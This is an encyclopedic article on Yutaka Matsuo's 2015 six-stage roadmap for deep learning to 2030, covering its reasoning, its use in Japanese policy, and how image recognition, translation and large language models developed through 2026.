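# Yutaka Matsuo's 2015 roadmap for deep learning to 2030

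## The forecast of 2014 and 2015: six stages and the reasons for their order

Yutaka Matsuo is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the University of Tokyo. In 2015 he published 人工知能は人間を超えるか (Will AI Surpass Humans?), a book for general readers about what AI could and could not yet do, and how far deep learning might advance it. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which find useful patterns in data by themselves. In September 2014 Matsuo had drawn a chart that divided deep learning's future into six stages, starting with image recognition and ending, by about 2030, with machines that gain knowledge from language. He included the chart in the book and showed it for years afterwards in talks to companies, ministries and students.

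Matsuo came to deep learning from web mining, the automatic extraction of information from websites. According to a review in *産業能率* (2016), a business magazine from Osaka, he wrote the book to correct lopsided ideas and excessive hopes about AI, and kept technical language to a minimum. His slide deck *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (2016), which has the same title as the book, lists the Okawa publishing prize he won in 2015 and a jury prize for business books he won in 2016. According to the biography in his *技術者の役割・未来* (2025) (The Role and Future of Engineers), he became a full professor in 2019 and chair of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council in 2023.

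The book appeared during what Matsuo called the third AI boom. He set out the history in *人工知能の未来* (2015) (The Future of AI), a seminar he gave that June at a government economics institute. In the first boom, from 1956 through the 1960s, researchers wrote programs that searched for solutions to puzzles and proofs. In the second, in the 1980s, they tried to write expert knowledge as rules, and Japan spent 57 billion yen on its "fifth-generation" computer project. Both booms ended in disappointment. The third was based on machine learning and accelerated after 2012, when a deep learning team won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu then hired the field's leading researchers or bought their companies.

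### Three old problems and one obstacle

Matsuo began by asking why nearly sixty years of research had not produced a machine that thinks as people do. The brain runs on electrical signals and chemical changes, and if thinking is information processing, a computer ought to be able to do it. AI researchers had several well-known explanations for the failure, and Matsuo claimed that three of them described the same obstacle.

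The most practical of the three was the design of features. A feature (特徴量) is a measurable property of the data that a program uses to recognise or predict something. In *人工知能の未解決問題とディープラーニング* (2016) (Unsolved Problems of AI and Deep Learning), a lecture to University of Tokyo students, Matsuo gave the example of telling dogs, cats and wolves apart in photographs. A programmer might decide that drooping ears and long eyes mean a dog, pointed ears and round eyes a cat, and pointed ears and long eyes a wolf, but some dogs have pointed ears. Such rules always have exceptions, however hard people work on them, even though people recognise the animals easily. Another of his examples was shogi, or Japanese chess. A program that receives only the position of each piece has 40 variables to learn from, while one that receives the relative positions of pieces taken three at a time has millions. Matsuo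 counted the discovery of such features, which a person had to think of first, among the reasons shogi programs had become strong.

The frame problem is the difficulty of telling a machine which of the countless consequences of an action matter. Matsuo retold a 1984 story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot has to fetch a battery from a room. The battery is on a wagon with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out with the bomb still on it, and the bomb explodes. The engineers build a second robot that also works out the side effects of its actions. It deduces that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn. The engineers then build a third robot and instruct it to ignore irrelevant consequences. It never enters the room, because it is busy finding thousands of irrelevant consequences and ignoring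 each one.

Symbol grounding means connecting a symbol, such as a word, to the thing in the world that it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1990. Matsuo's example was the zebra. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise a zebra at first sight. Earlier computer systems could store the sentence "zebra = horse + stripes" and combine it with other sentences, but they did not connect the words "horse" and "stripes" to what horses and stripes look like.

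Matsuo argued that in all three cases a person had to look at the world, decide what was worth noticing and build the model, and the machine could only calculate afterwards. Older AI began with the names of concepts. He described the proper sequence with terms from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure: features come out of the data, these make up a concept (the signified), and the concept then receives a name (the signifier).

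The reduction works well for feature design and symbol grounding, where the missing piece is clearly a concept drawn from data. It is less convincing for the frame problem, because a robot might have an excellent concept of bombs and still not know when to stop thinking about wall colours. Matsuo seems to have found this part harder to phrase. In a March talk to a semiconductor industry workshop, also titled *人工知能の未来* (2015), he attributed the frame problem to a failure to acquire knowledge from data and so fix the frame. By June he had rewritten the point in terms of features, which brought it into line with the other two problems.

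### How a network finds its own features

Matsuo explained the learning of features with the autoencoder, a neural network whose correct output is its own input. Take a handwritten digit made up of 784 pixels. The network passes the pixel values through a hidden layer in the middle and tries to reproduce all 784 at the far end. Training works as it does for other networks. The computer adds up the squared errors,

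f = Σ (correctᵢ − predictedᵢ)²,

and adjusts the strength of the connections, over and over, to make f smaller. For a network that reads digits, the correct answer is a label such as "3", which a person has supplied. For an autoencoder it is the original image, so no one needs to label anything.

Training a network to reproduce its input is useful because of what forms in the hidden layer. The reproduction itself seems pointless, and Matsuo, borrowing a comparison from the writer and engineer Jeff Hawkins, likened it to handing a shopkeeper a 10,000-yen note and getting a 10,000-yen note back. But to rebuild a picture from a compressed version, the network has to keep whatever distinguishes that picture from others, so the compressed version can serve as a set of features that no person designed. Engineers can stack such layers, so that each one compresses the features found by the layer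 below. Matsuo's favourite illustration was a 2012 Google experiment, in which a network trained on images from YouTube developed units that responded to lines and dots in its lower layers and to human faces and cats in its higher layers.

Matsuo acknowledged that the idea was old; Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar network in Japan around 1980. The main changes since then were greater computing power and tricks for making the features robust, such as adding noise to the data or cutting connections during training. In the 2016 lecture, Matsuo also noted that another design, the convolutional network, had become standard for images. The system that won the 2012 contest learned from labelled pictures, so the autoencoder is better taken as an explanation of how features can emerge than as the technology that drove the boom.

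Matsuo concluded from this that researchers should return to their original belief that human-like intelligence was possible, because the reason they had been unable to build it was now gone. However, removing a known obstacle does not show that it was the last one. In *ディープラーニングの先にあるもの* (What Lies Beyond Deep Learning), slides for a ministry working group in early 2016, Matsuo answered this objection by saying that he saw no large wall ahead and thought researchers should work as if there were none.

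### The six stages

Each stage on the chart widens what the network takes in. The labels changed a little between versions, and those below follow the English slides Matsuo wrote for his 2016 talk *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*

In the **image** stage, the network learns visual features from pictures, which makes recognition more accurate. Matsuo listed two applications for this stage, advertising and diagnosis from medical images. It was already under way when he drew the chart.

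In the **multimodal data** stage, the input combines several kinds of observation, such as images, sound and pressure sensor readings. Features now span different senses and periods of time, so a machine can predict what someone is about to do, read emotions or notice that something is out of place. The chart places security and surveillance at this stage, along with "big data" and Pepper, a humanoid robot sold by the Japanese company SoftBank.

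**Robotics.** In the first two stages, the machine only observes. In the third, it also records its own actions and learns their consequences by combining both kinds of data. It can then make plans, and Matsuo expected this stage to solve the frame problem. This is plausible because a robot that has learned what happens to the load when it pulls a wagon has less need for a list of consequences. Applications at this stage include self-driving cars, farm automation and logistics, particularly last-mile delivery.

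The fourth stage, **interaction**, differs subtly from the third. The machine uses trial and error to discover features of the world that it could not learn by looking. For example, it can tell whether an object is soft only by pressing it. Matsuo's 2015 slides match concepts formed by observation to nouns, and concepts formed through action to verbs and to the adjectives and adverbs that describe how an action goes. He thought that a machine at this stage could also be creative, by finding new solutions through experiment. A later version of the chart mentions technology for touching gently. The applications are housework and nursing care, "understanding others", and the replacement of emotional labour, meaning work in which managing feelings is part of the job.

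In the **symbol grounding** stage, the machine first learns words, by matching them to concepts it already has from seeing and acting. This solves the zebra problem, and language understanding is supposed to follow from it. Matsuo linked this stage to translation and online sales to customers abroad.

**Knowledge from language.** In the last stage, the machine takes in large amounts of text, whose words it can now connect to the world, and forms more abstract concepts than direct experience would give it. Matsuo expected this to overcome the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", which he explained with the English sentence "He saw a woman in the garden with a telescope." A translator into Japanese has to decide who is in the garden and who has the telescope, and does so by knowing what is likely. A man looking through a telescope at a woman in a garden is more likely than a woman standing there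 holding one. Nobody could type in all the knowledge of this sort that translation requires. The applications are education, secretarial work and general support for white-collar workers, and the slides also mention predicting how society will develop.

The telescope sentence conflicts with the order of the stages, because Matsuo put translation in stage five but the knowledge he said it needs in stage six. He presumably expected much of that knowledge to come from seeing and acting, before any reading.

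### Why language comes after action

Matsuo often summarized the six stages as recognition, movement and language. He explained that order most fully in a November 2016 lecture to business people, *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* (The Accelerating Evolution of AI and Its Effects on Industry and Society).

One reason for the order was that children see first, then learn to move, then speak. Matsuo connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what small children do easily is harder for machines than what experts do. By the 1970s, programs could prove theorems and help with medical diagnosis, but they could not stack toy blocks. He expected that if extracting features from the physical world had been the hard part, and machines could now do it, they would gain abilities in the same order as children.

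Matsuo also described people as animals that observe the world, process patterns and act, and that have built a system of symbols on top of this. He proposed, as a simplification, that understanding a sentence means being able to turn it into an image or a film, and to turn images back into sentences. Someone who hears that a balloon is flying, for example, can picture it and then imagine what would happen if it burst. Translation software of the time instead picked the Japanese sentence that was statistically most likely to correspond to the English one. In Matsuo's account, real translation would turn the English sentence into an image of what it describes, and then turn that image into a Japanese sentence.

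Earlier researchers had made similar arguments for embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. In *人工知能の未来*, a third talk with that title, given to a ministry panel in early 2016, Matsuo supported them by remarking that dogs and cats learn to move skilfully without advanced language. This is a good argument that machines can learn to move before they learn language, but the roadmap depends on the claim that they cannot learn language first, which the argument does not establish.

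His definition of understanding has a similar gap. Turning sentences into pictures and back requires the first two stages, but does not obviously require stages three and four. In the same November lecture, he cited programs that captioned photographs and others that drew pictures from captions as signs that research was beginning to reach language understanding, though none of these programs had a body or had ever handled an object.

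### Dates, order and how to test them

The chart's horizontal axis marks five years: 2007, 2014, 2020, 2025 and 2030. Matsuo's timeline of AI dates the start of deep learning to 2007. The six stages run along the axis, but none is dated, so any exact date for household robots, for example, is a reader's estimate. Matsuo was more definite about the end point, telling the November 2016 audience that he had drawn the chart believing the whole sequence would happen by about 2030. He also said true automatic translation would take ten to fifteen years, which means between 2026 and 2031. In the 2015 slides, he forecast that in five to fifteen years, or roughly 2020 to 2030, AI would take over most monitoring work and office routines such as compiling sales figures in a spreadsheet. Management and high-grade personal service would stay with people even after that.

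The chart also leaves unclear what is supposed to happen at a given date. A red triangle on the original showed how far published research had got by 2014, which suggests that the stages track research results. The applications printed beneath the stages were expected later. When Matsuo revised the chart in December 2015, he added a note that industrial use follows research by two or three years, by longer where hardware is involved, and by longer still where laws and institutions have to change.

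The forecast makes two claims that can be checked against events. The first is that all six stages will arrive by about 2030, in a steady progression from 2014. The second is about their order and has a mild and a strict form. The mild form predicts that skilled action will arrive before language understanding. The strict form is that language understanding depends on perception and action, so a machine without them could handle words but never understand them.

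Matsuo did not say how to judge whether a stage had been reached. Given the lag he described, each stage needs two tests. The first is whether someone has shown the ability, and the second is whether the attached application is in ordinary use, meaning that customers routinely rely on it outside trials and demonstrations.

| Stage | Ability shown | Application in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | Recognises objects in pictures about as well as people do | Diagnosis from images, advertising |
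| 2. Multimodal data | Combines images, sound and other signals to predict behaviour or detect anomalies | Security and surveillance |
| 3. Robotics | Learns the effects of its own actions and plans with them in changing surroundings | Self-driving cars, logistics, farm automation |
| 4. Interaction | Learns about objects by handling them, and adapts its touch to the situation | Housework, nursing care |
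| 5. Symbol grounding | Connects words with what it perceives, and translates by meaning | Translation, online selling abroad |
| 6. Knowledge from language | Acquires knowledge from large amounts of text and applies it to new questions | Education, secretarial and white-collar support |

### Matsuo's answer to the title

Matsuo came close to answering yes to the question in the book's title, at least as far as ability was concerned. He saw nothing the brain does that a computer could not do in principle, and he described deep learning as a general technology that might one day replace all white-collar labour. He and two colleagues also ran a study group on "whole brain architecture", whose stated aim was AI at the human level and beyond.

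He was much more doubtful about a technological singularity, the point at which an AI can build one slightly better than itself, starting runaway improvement. His slides illustrated the idea with arithmetic. Multiplying 0.9 by itself a thousand times gives practically zero, while doing the same with 1.1 gives a practically infinite number (about 2.5 × 10⁴¹). In June 2015 he described his opinion of the singularity as negative and gave his reason as the formula "human = intelligence + life". He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve a problem once something has set the goal. Living things have their own goals, such as surviving, reproducing and protecting their companions, because evolution eliminated those without such goals.

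In the March slides, Matsuo gave a flat "No" to the question of whether AI would conquer humanity. He considered two ways it might happen. Someone might create artificial life and make it intelligent, but research on artificial life had hardly advanced. Or someone might give an intelligent machine the attributes of life. The programmer would then have to specify how the machine preserves itself, multiplies and evolves, and build in matching instincts and desires. Matsuo thought such a machine would almost certainly not work. He also did not accept that a problem-solving system would start to want things once it passed some level of ability.

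This argument addresses whether a machine would have ambitions. It does not change the arithmetic of repeated improvement, which does not require a will to live, because engineers can set an AI the goal of building a better one. Matsuo's own worries were about people. He warned of criminal and military uses, and of a few private companies, particularly American ones, monopolising the technology. Since machines would become ever better at reaching whatever goal they were given, he expected choosing the goals to become the harder question, one for philosophers, lawyers and economists as much as for engineers.

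## How the roadmap was revised and used in Japan, 2015 to 2026

In December 2015, fifteen months after drawing the chart, Matsuo revised it. Early in 2016 he showed both versions to a working group of Japan's communications ministry. They have the same stages, applications and years along the axis. Matsuo did not say how many years the change represented. He explained it most clearly in a November 2016 lecture, where he said the red triangle marking the front of published research had by then reached the edge of language understanding. He compared image recognition to the highest pass on a route and said research was moving very fast beyond it. The revision therefore seems to concern how far research had got, rather than when the sequence would end.

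A published paper is an easy standard to meet, though. By this standard, research had passed the robotics and interaction stages in two years, based on a few laboratory machines.

After the charts, Matsuo showed the working group three results. The first was a network trained on Atari video games to predict the next frames from the player's action. He described it as an autoencoder with an action inserted in the middle, and as progress on what was supposed to be the hard part of the robotics stage. The other two were the captioning and drawing programs that he cited again in November. The drawing program drew a stop sign flying in blue skies from a caption, which showed that it was not just looking up an existing photograph. He also mentioned Go, where people had expected a computer to beat a top professional in about 2025. Google's AlphaGo did so in March 2016.

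### The chart in government documents

The communications ministry printed its own version of the roadmap in the 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications. In the section *人工知能（AI）の現状と未来* (The Present and Future of AI), officials described the stages in prose and a table, citing page 183 of Matsuo's book and a report from one of the ministry's panels. They also used the book elsewhere, including for a list of thirteen Japanese researchers' definitions of AI.

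The table puts 2014 beside image recognition and 2015 beside multimodal recognition, which is more exact than any date on Matsuo's chart. It ends at 2020, omitting the chart's 2025 and 2030. A reader could easily take this for a forecast ten years faster than the book's. The ministry probably did not intend a faster forecast, since in the prose it gives no year for any later stage and introduces the sequence as one example of what experts expect.

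The working group that had seen both charts made less use of them. Its *AI・脳研究 WG 報告書（案）* (2016) (Draft Report of the AI and Brain Research Working Group), written for the Information and Communications Council, cites a lecture by Matsuo as a source for its timeline of AI's history. In the council's draft strategy, *次世代人工知能推進戦略* (2016) (Strategy for Promoting Next-Generation AI), the members set out a different view of the future. They expected AI based on large amounts of data to merge with AI modelled on the brain. They also thought Japan could compete in communication and business services because it had good databases of language and brain activity, whereas Matsuo was telling companies at the time to leave that kind of business to the Americans.

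The same draft strategy reprints a forecast that looks much more like the roadmap. NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial technology, published the forecast in April 2016. It divides AI into recognition, movement and language, and unlike Matsuo's chart, it assigns a time period to each step.

| | By 2020 | 2020 to 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Recognises objects and facial expressions as well as people do | Uses context in particular fields | Uses cultural and social background in any field |
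| Movement | Learns to handle rigid and soft objects | Handles objects safely in many practical tasks | Handling skills spread throughout society |
| Language | Turns images into text and back | Connects text with movement and several senses | Gains knowledge on a large scale; translates and converses as well as people do |

NEDO thus expected progress on language later than Matsuo, who expected the whole sequence by about 2030. It shared his assumption that words must be tied to movement before a machine can learn much from text. It is unclear whether NEDO took this assumption from him. Matsuo had led the planning team at the national AI research centre since 2015, and NEDO's main AI project was based there. But Tetsuya Ogata, a professor at Waseda University, thought similarly. He told the ministry for the same White Paper that applications would begin with recognition and that uses involving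 robots would develop alongside it.

### Child AI, adult AI and the two routes

Matsuo based his advice to industry on the order of the stages. He first distinguished "adult" AI from "child" AI. Adult AI, such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and Apple's assistant Siri, appears to do an expert's work but relies on features designed by people. Child AI is deep learning, which does things a small child can do. He expected adult AI to improve existing services in medicine, finance and education, and child AI to create new industries.

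The driverless cars of 2016 were adult AI in this sense. They relied on very precise maps and measurements of their own position, and Matsuo doubted that they could cope with a busy city centre or the aftermath of an earthquake. His division is not entirely consistent, since he listed the Pepper robot as adult AI but also put it on his chart as an application of deep learning.

He then described two routes by which companies might build machines that help people at home and at work. On the information route, companies build software that manages email and schedules and answers questions, much as a secretary does, and customers value it for convenience. On the motor route, companies build machines that move, process and handle things, and customers need them above all to be reliable. Matsuo compared the routes to two qualifying groups in a tournament. He told the November 2016 audience that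 Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had left Japanese companies no opening in the first group, and that English-speaking countries would always have the advantage there. He thought no company in the world had yet qualified from the second group, and that Japanese makers of cars, industrial robots, farm machinery and household appliances could win it and meet Google in the final.

This advice depends heavily on the roadmap's order. In his slides for the ministry, Matsuo argued that building on manufacturing was right scientifically as well as commercially, because movement comes after recognition in the study of intelligence. If machines mastered language before skilled movement, the information route would produce results sooner, and Japan would have chosen the slower route.

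There were other reasons for the bet. Japanese academics did ordinary research on web search in the late 1990s, but could no longer compete once search became a huge industry. Matsuo remembered this and did not want to repeat it. Physical products would also sell abroad without a language barrier. Japan was short of workers too, and the population aged 15 to 64 was projected in the council's draft strategy to fall by about 13.3 million between 2010 and 2030.

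Matsuo usually named farming, construction and food processing as the most promising fields. Plants, soil and food vary in size, colour and shape, so machines that repeat a fixed movement cannot handle them. He liked to use the example of tomatoes, which take a lot of labour to pick. No tomato-picking robot was in general use, because machines could not see the tomatoes properly or pull them off skilfully. A company that sold such a robot early could collect pictures from every farm, use them to improve recognition, sell more robots and collect more pictures. It could later charge farmers for spotting diseased plants. He also proposed machines for nursing care and for dismantling nuclear reactors.

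Matsuo added a technical reason in a talk published by the railway company JR East. He said that purchase records and logs of people's movements were poorly suited to deep learning, while images and video were well suited to it and combined naturally with sensors and machinery.

Matsuo revised the chart accordingly in a version from 2017 or later. He dropped "understanding others" and the replacement of emotional labour from the interaction stage, and listed cooking and cleaning beside nursing care. He also added construction to the robotics stage. The later chart reads more like a list of markets for machinery makers than a general account of intelligence.

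### What came of the advice

National policy had much in common with Matsuo's advice. The research centre where he worked, which opened in May 2015, chose manufacturing as one of three fields to combine with AI, citing Japan's strength in industrial robots and cars. NEDO's project on AI and robots had a budget of 3.06 billion yen for the 2016 fiscal year. In April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered a plan for turning AI research into industry and the creation of a council to direct the work of three ministries. Officials may not have been following the roadmap, since Japan's ageing population and robot industry gave them the same reasons to act.

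In *AIの現状と戦略* (The State of AI and a Strategy), slides for a government council in 2022, Matsuo wrote that he had recommended deep learning since 2014 but that the state had not concentrated its research on it enough. He now advised Japan to follow the leaders honestly and look for openings along the way. He warned against plans in the style of "Imperial Headquarters announcements", the wartime bulletins that have become a Japanese byword for false claims of victory.

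Matsuo's influence is easier to trace in teaching and new companies. His first deep learning course, in 2015, had 28 students. By February 2021 his laboratory had taught AI and data science to more than 6,000 students and working people, according to slides it prepared for the government's tax commission. In the same slides, Matsuo again argued for combining deep learning with hardware. He said that American start-ups did well where software was enough, and that Japan should compete where manufacturing mattered more and rivals were fewer. The slides also list twelve start-ups connected with the laboratory. Only three of the descriptions mention manufacturing, including that of DeepX, which supplies deep learning to manufacturers. The others include a news app, a crowdfunding site and a developer of Japanese language AI. Even the companies closest to Matsuo, then, mostly took something like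 the information route.

Matsuo took on more public positions over this period. The profile in his talk to the health and labour ministry, *AIの技術革新の進展による社会への影響について* (How Advances in AI Technology Will Affect Society), already lists panels on industrial policy, the future of work and communications. In 2017 he helped found the Japan Deep Learning Association and became its head. He joined the board of the technology investor SoftBank Group in 2019 and the government's council on "new capitalism" in 2021. From 2024, besides chairing the AI Strategy Council, he chaired a government study group on rules and institutions for AI. By February 2025, when the cabinet approved a bill to promote the development and use of AI, he was advising on AI policy as a whole. These appointments are weak evidence of whether ministers accepted his order of stages.

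### Objections

Matsuo ended his early 2016 slides with nine objections he expected to hear, and conceded many of them. He agreed that deep learning was good with images but could not do other things, and said this was why embodiment and symbol processing mattered. He also agreed that people had been doing this for years, but said the timing was now right. He accepted that faster computers explained much of the progress, but didn't see this as a reason to dismiss it. He was not troubled by the lack of theory, because he thought theory usually comes later in fast-moving fields.

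Matsuo was less patient with people who called deep learning a fashion or expected the boom to end like earlier ones. His reply to both began "Are you a critic?" Asked whether Japan could win, he answered that it would be tough, but that a strategy was possible if it took the difficulty into account. He had been more hopeful in mid-2015, when he told an interviewer that Japan could catch up in around two years if it trained enough engineers. None of the nine objections was to the order of the roadmap's stages.

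That interview appeared in *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a collection published by NIRA, a Tokyo policy institute. The collection also contains a sharp disagreement about the last stages of the roadmap. Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, was leading a project to test whether AI could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Her team's system scored around 50 in each subject of the practice examinations, on a scale where 50 is average. Arai compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most, and said it would not lead to an understanding of meaning, even if examination scores rose.

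The comparison fairly describes the simplest autoencoders, but deeper networks can represent far more complicated patterns, so it does not settle what they could eventually learn. Arai also thought AI at the level her project had reached could replace around 30 per cent of white-collar staff. Matsuo put support for office workers at the very end of his chart, after machines had learned what words mean, whereas Arai expected machines to take over much of that work without understanding it.

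### AI for robots in 2026

By late 2026, "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, had become the usual name for the field in which Matsuo had wanted Japan to compete. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs the University of Tokyo's AI centre, discussed Japan's prospects in a lecture on 13 November. The journalist Kazumichi Moriyama reported the lecture in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* (Can AI Have Humanity and Morality?, 2026). Kuniyoshi also directs the robot programme of Moonshot, a government scheme for ambitious research. The programme aims to develop robots by 2050 that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. Its current phase, from 2026 to 2030, concentrates on general-purpose robots.

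Kuniyoshi's reasons are close to those Matsuo gave ten years earlier. Construction, manufacturing and farming lack workers, and he sees no way to keep society running without very large numbers of robots. He imagines more than two humanoid robots per person, moving to wherever they are needed. He also cites a forecast that the world market for humanoids will reach 8.7 trillion dollars in 2050, about 3.5 times the size of today's car industry.

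The competition has changed, however. Matsuo's slides of early 2016 described foreign companies and researchers as uncomfortable with machines and robots. Kuniyoshi said that the United States and China were now far ahead in the large AI models, reinforcement learning and simulation that such robots need, and that Japan had little chance of beating them in those areas. He still wanted Japan to develop its own basic models, in case it lost access to foreign ones. He also proposed building on embodiment, the way human abilities develop, and what he called humanity. His example was a woodworking shop where a robot assists a master craftsman, learns the craft and helps to teach newcomers.

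Two of these three themes, embodiment and development, also appear in Matsuo's argument for the roadmap. Both are older than the roadmap, so it did not necessarily influence Kuniyoshi's programme.

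## Recognition and language since 2015: what happened to stages one, two, five and six

Stage one was nearly complete when Matsuo's book came out. His early 2016 slides list error rates from ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2011 winner, which did not use deep learning, got 25.7 per cent wrong. Deep learning cut the winning error rate to 16.4 per cent in 2012 and 6.7 per cent in 2014. A person got 5.1 per cent wrong, and in February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.9 per cent.

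These figures measure a fairly narrow ability, and they don't show whether a program can judge distances or tell what is happening in a scene. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and it made an error only if none of them was right. The human score came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, and many of the categories are breeds of dog that most people could not name. Still, the figures show that machines could name the object in a photograph about as well as a careful person, which is all the first test requires. The chart places image recognition at about 2014, so the ability arrived on time.

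Its applications followed at different speeds. The same slides include an outdoor security camera that used deep learning, announced in January 2016. They also include a report from that month that a system by the American company Enlitic detected lung cancer better than people. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, though authorisation does not show how often doctors rely on them.

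### Multimodal perception came with captions

Some systems have followed the path Matsuo expected for stage two, learning from video and sensor readings. In his April 2025 talk *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (The Latest Trends in AI and the Growth of Its Ecosystem), he listed a project with a chemical plant to detect faults early and identify their causes. He also described Wavelogy, a start-up from one of Japan's technical colleges, which had begun trials with two cities and the telecoms company KDDI to find leaking water pipes by sound. Both projects involve noticing that something is out of place, an ability he had put in this stage, but each system is built for a single job.

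The more general models learned from pictures paired with text. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions. The model can then compare a new photograph with descriptions that were not paired with any image in training.

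Matsuo's sequence left words until stage five. In CLIP, words help to form the visual concepts, so part of stage five happens during stage two. Methods also moved from language to vision. Matsuo noted in *人工知能の活用と未来* (The Uses and Future of AI, 2021) that researchers had applied the transformer, a network design developed for language, to images, where it already performed about as well as the latest networks trained on labelled pictures.

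Both tests for stage two are largely met, since machines can combine several kinds of data and security cameras that use deep learning have been on sale for years. The chart does not date this stage but places it well before language. However, CLIP appeared a year after GPT-3, the language model that showed how much a machine could learn from text.

### Translation by way of images

Matsuo gave his fullest account of stage five in a 2016 conference paper, *Deep Learningから身体性、シンボルグラウンディングへ* (From Deep Learning to Embodiment and Symbol Grounding). He explained there that the "images" a machine would use to understand and translate sentences were closer to experiences, meaning records over time of what a body senses and does.

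He listed several difficulties. Many abstract ideas are hard to show on film. A machine has no sense of beauty or taste, although he wondered whether it could learn about these by watching people, as someone who avoids nattō (fermented soybeans) can learn about it from those who eat it. He also asked whether a machine without humanlike senses and limbs could form concepts that people would recognise. He allowed that a body need not be physical and that a program might have a kind of body inside a game such as Go, but he thought any simplified world would lose too much of the real one's complexity.

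In *Professor Matsuo, which way will the future of AI and advertising go?*, a talk published in February 2017, Matsuo and Namikawa (2017) discussed translation through images with an audience from the advertising industry. Matsuo said that Google Translate had just switched to deep learning and that its translation of a research paper was now almost understandable. Google's system, however, was a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages, and it translated directly from one to the other without using images.

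Matsuo's group tested the image route to translation. His 2021 report on a research grant of 58.6 million yen, which covered 2016 to 2020, describes a model trained on photographs with captions in English and German. The model estimated hidden variables meant to represent what the picture and the sentence had in common, and used them to produce the translation. It scored slightly higher than conventional methods on a standard measure of translation quality, but another team had already published nearly the same method, also with small gains. Matsuo concluded that turning language into images did not directly improve translation, because much of what people say cannot be shown in a picture.

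This was evidence against his 2017 example, but he did not take it as evidence against grounding. He decided that a machine instead needed a world model, which it can use to simulate its surroundings and predict what will happen next. The group spent the rest of the grant on world models and reinforcement learning.

### How predicting text produced language

The method that succeeded was simpler. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For each word *wₜ* in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible word, given the words before it. Training reduces the total

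L = −Σ log p(*wₜ* | *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the correct answer. In this respect the method resembles the autoencoder Matsuo described in 2015.

Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict the next word. If a text contains an English sentence followed by "In Japanese:", the best prediction is a translation. The best prediction after a question is often the answer, and the second half of a line of dialogue in a novel depends on what the speaker knows and wants. A model trained on enough text can therefore learn to translate, answer questions and hold a conversation without separate training for each.

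Earlier language models could not do this. Sadao Kurohashi, director of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, explained why in *AIを受容した先に見える未来* (The Future beyond Accepting AI, 2025). Those models treated each word as a separate symbol and used only the two or three words before the one they were predicting. Neural networks instead represent a word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "apple" lies near "orange". The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, let the network learn which earlier words matter at each position, however far back.

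Progress was then very fast. Matsuo tracked it using GLUE, a set of tests in which a program must judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one statement follows from another. His *AIの進化と日本の戦略* (2023) (The Evolution of AI and Japan's Strategy) included a graph, drawn by his laboratory by March 2020, of scores rising by about 25 per cent in two years from 2018 and passing the human score of 87.1. GLUE consists mostly of short multiple-choice problems, so exceeding the human score does not show that a program can converse.

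GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was stronger evidence. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples of it. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. Its training went beyond text prediction. People wrote sample answers, then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used it to reward the first for answers that people would prefer. This is reinforcement learning, but the trial and error involved sentences and human opinions, not physical objects.

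Specialists had not expected so much from text. Kurohashi said that every researcher in the field had been aiming for such progress, but none had thought it would come so suddenly. A report on language processing by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency also described the results as better than first expected, citing the ability to do arithmetic without being explicitly taught as an example.

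Matsuo had expected true automatic translation in 2026 at the earliest. In December 2020 he said that neural translation already equalled or surpassed people, so by performance it was about six years early. Tadahiro Taniguchi, who studies how robots and people come to share symbols, has since written in an article on ChatGPT's wider effects that it translates between Japanese and English better than the specialised systems before it.

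Translation also now works in everyday use. Even small organisations can offer it cheaply, as a trial in the city of Mitoyo in June 2023 showed. Matsuo described the trial in *生成AIの進展と活用可能性* (Progress in Generative AI and Its Potential Uses, 2023). When a resident asks how to throw away a battery, for example, the system finds the relevant line on the city's website and a language model writes the answer. It can reply in English, Korean, Vietnamese, Chinese or Spanish, although all the city's information is in Japanese.

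### Knowledge from text

The chart puts the last stage at about 2030, but in 2022 ChatGPT could already apply knowledge from text to new questions, though unreliably. Much better evidence came in Matsuo's April 2025 talk, where he reported that two language models had passed the 2025 entrance examination for the University of Tokyo's medical course, the hardest in Japan to enter. Teachers from a large cram school marked the papers, including the written answers. The pass mark was 368.7 out of 550. OpenAI's o1 scored 374, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 369.

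This was far above the average marks of Noriko Arai's earlier system. It does not settle her objection that scoring high is not the same as understanding, but it shows that a machine could reach the top of the scale without any experience of moving or handling things.

In 2026 AI companies also announced new results in mathematics. That September the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Don't Be Fooled by AI Companies' Hype) that the results were less original than they looked. But this stage only requires a machine to apply what it has read to new questions, so even an unoriginal result can meet the test.

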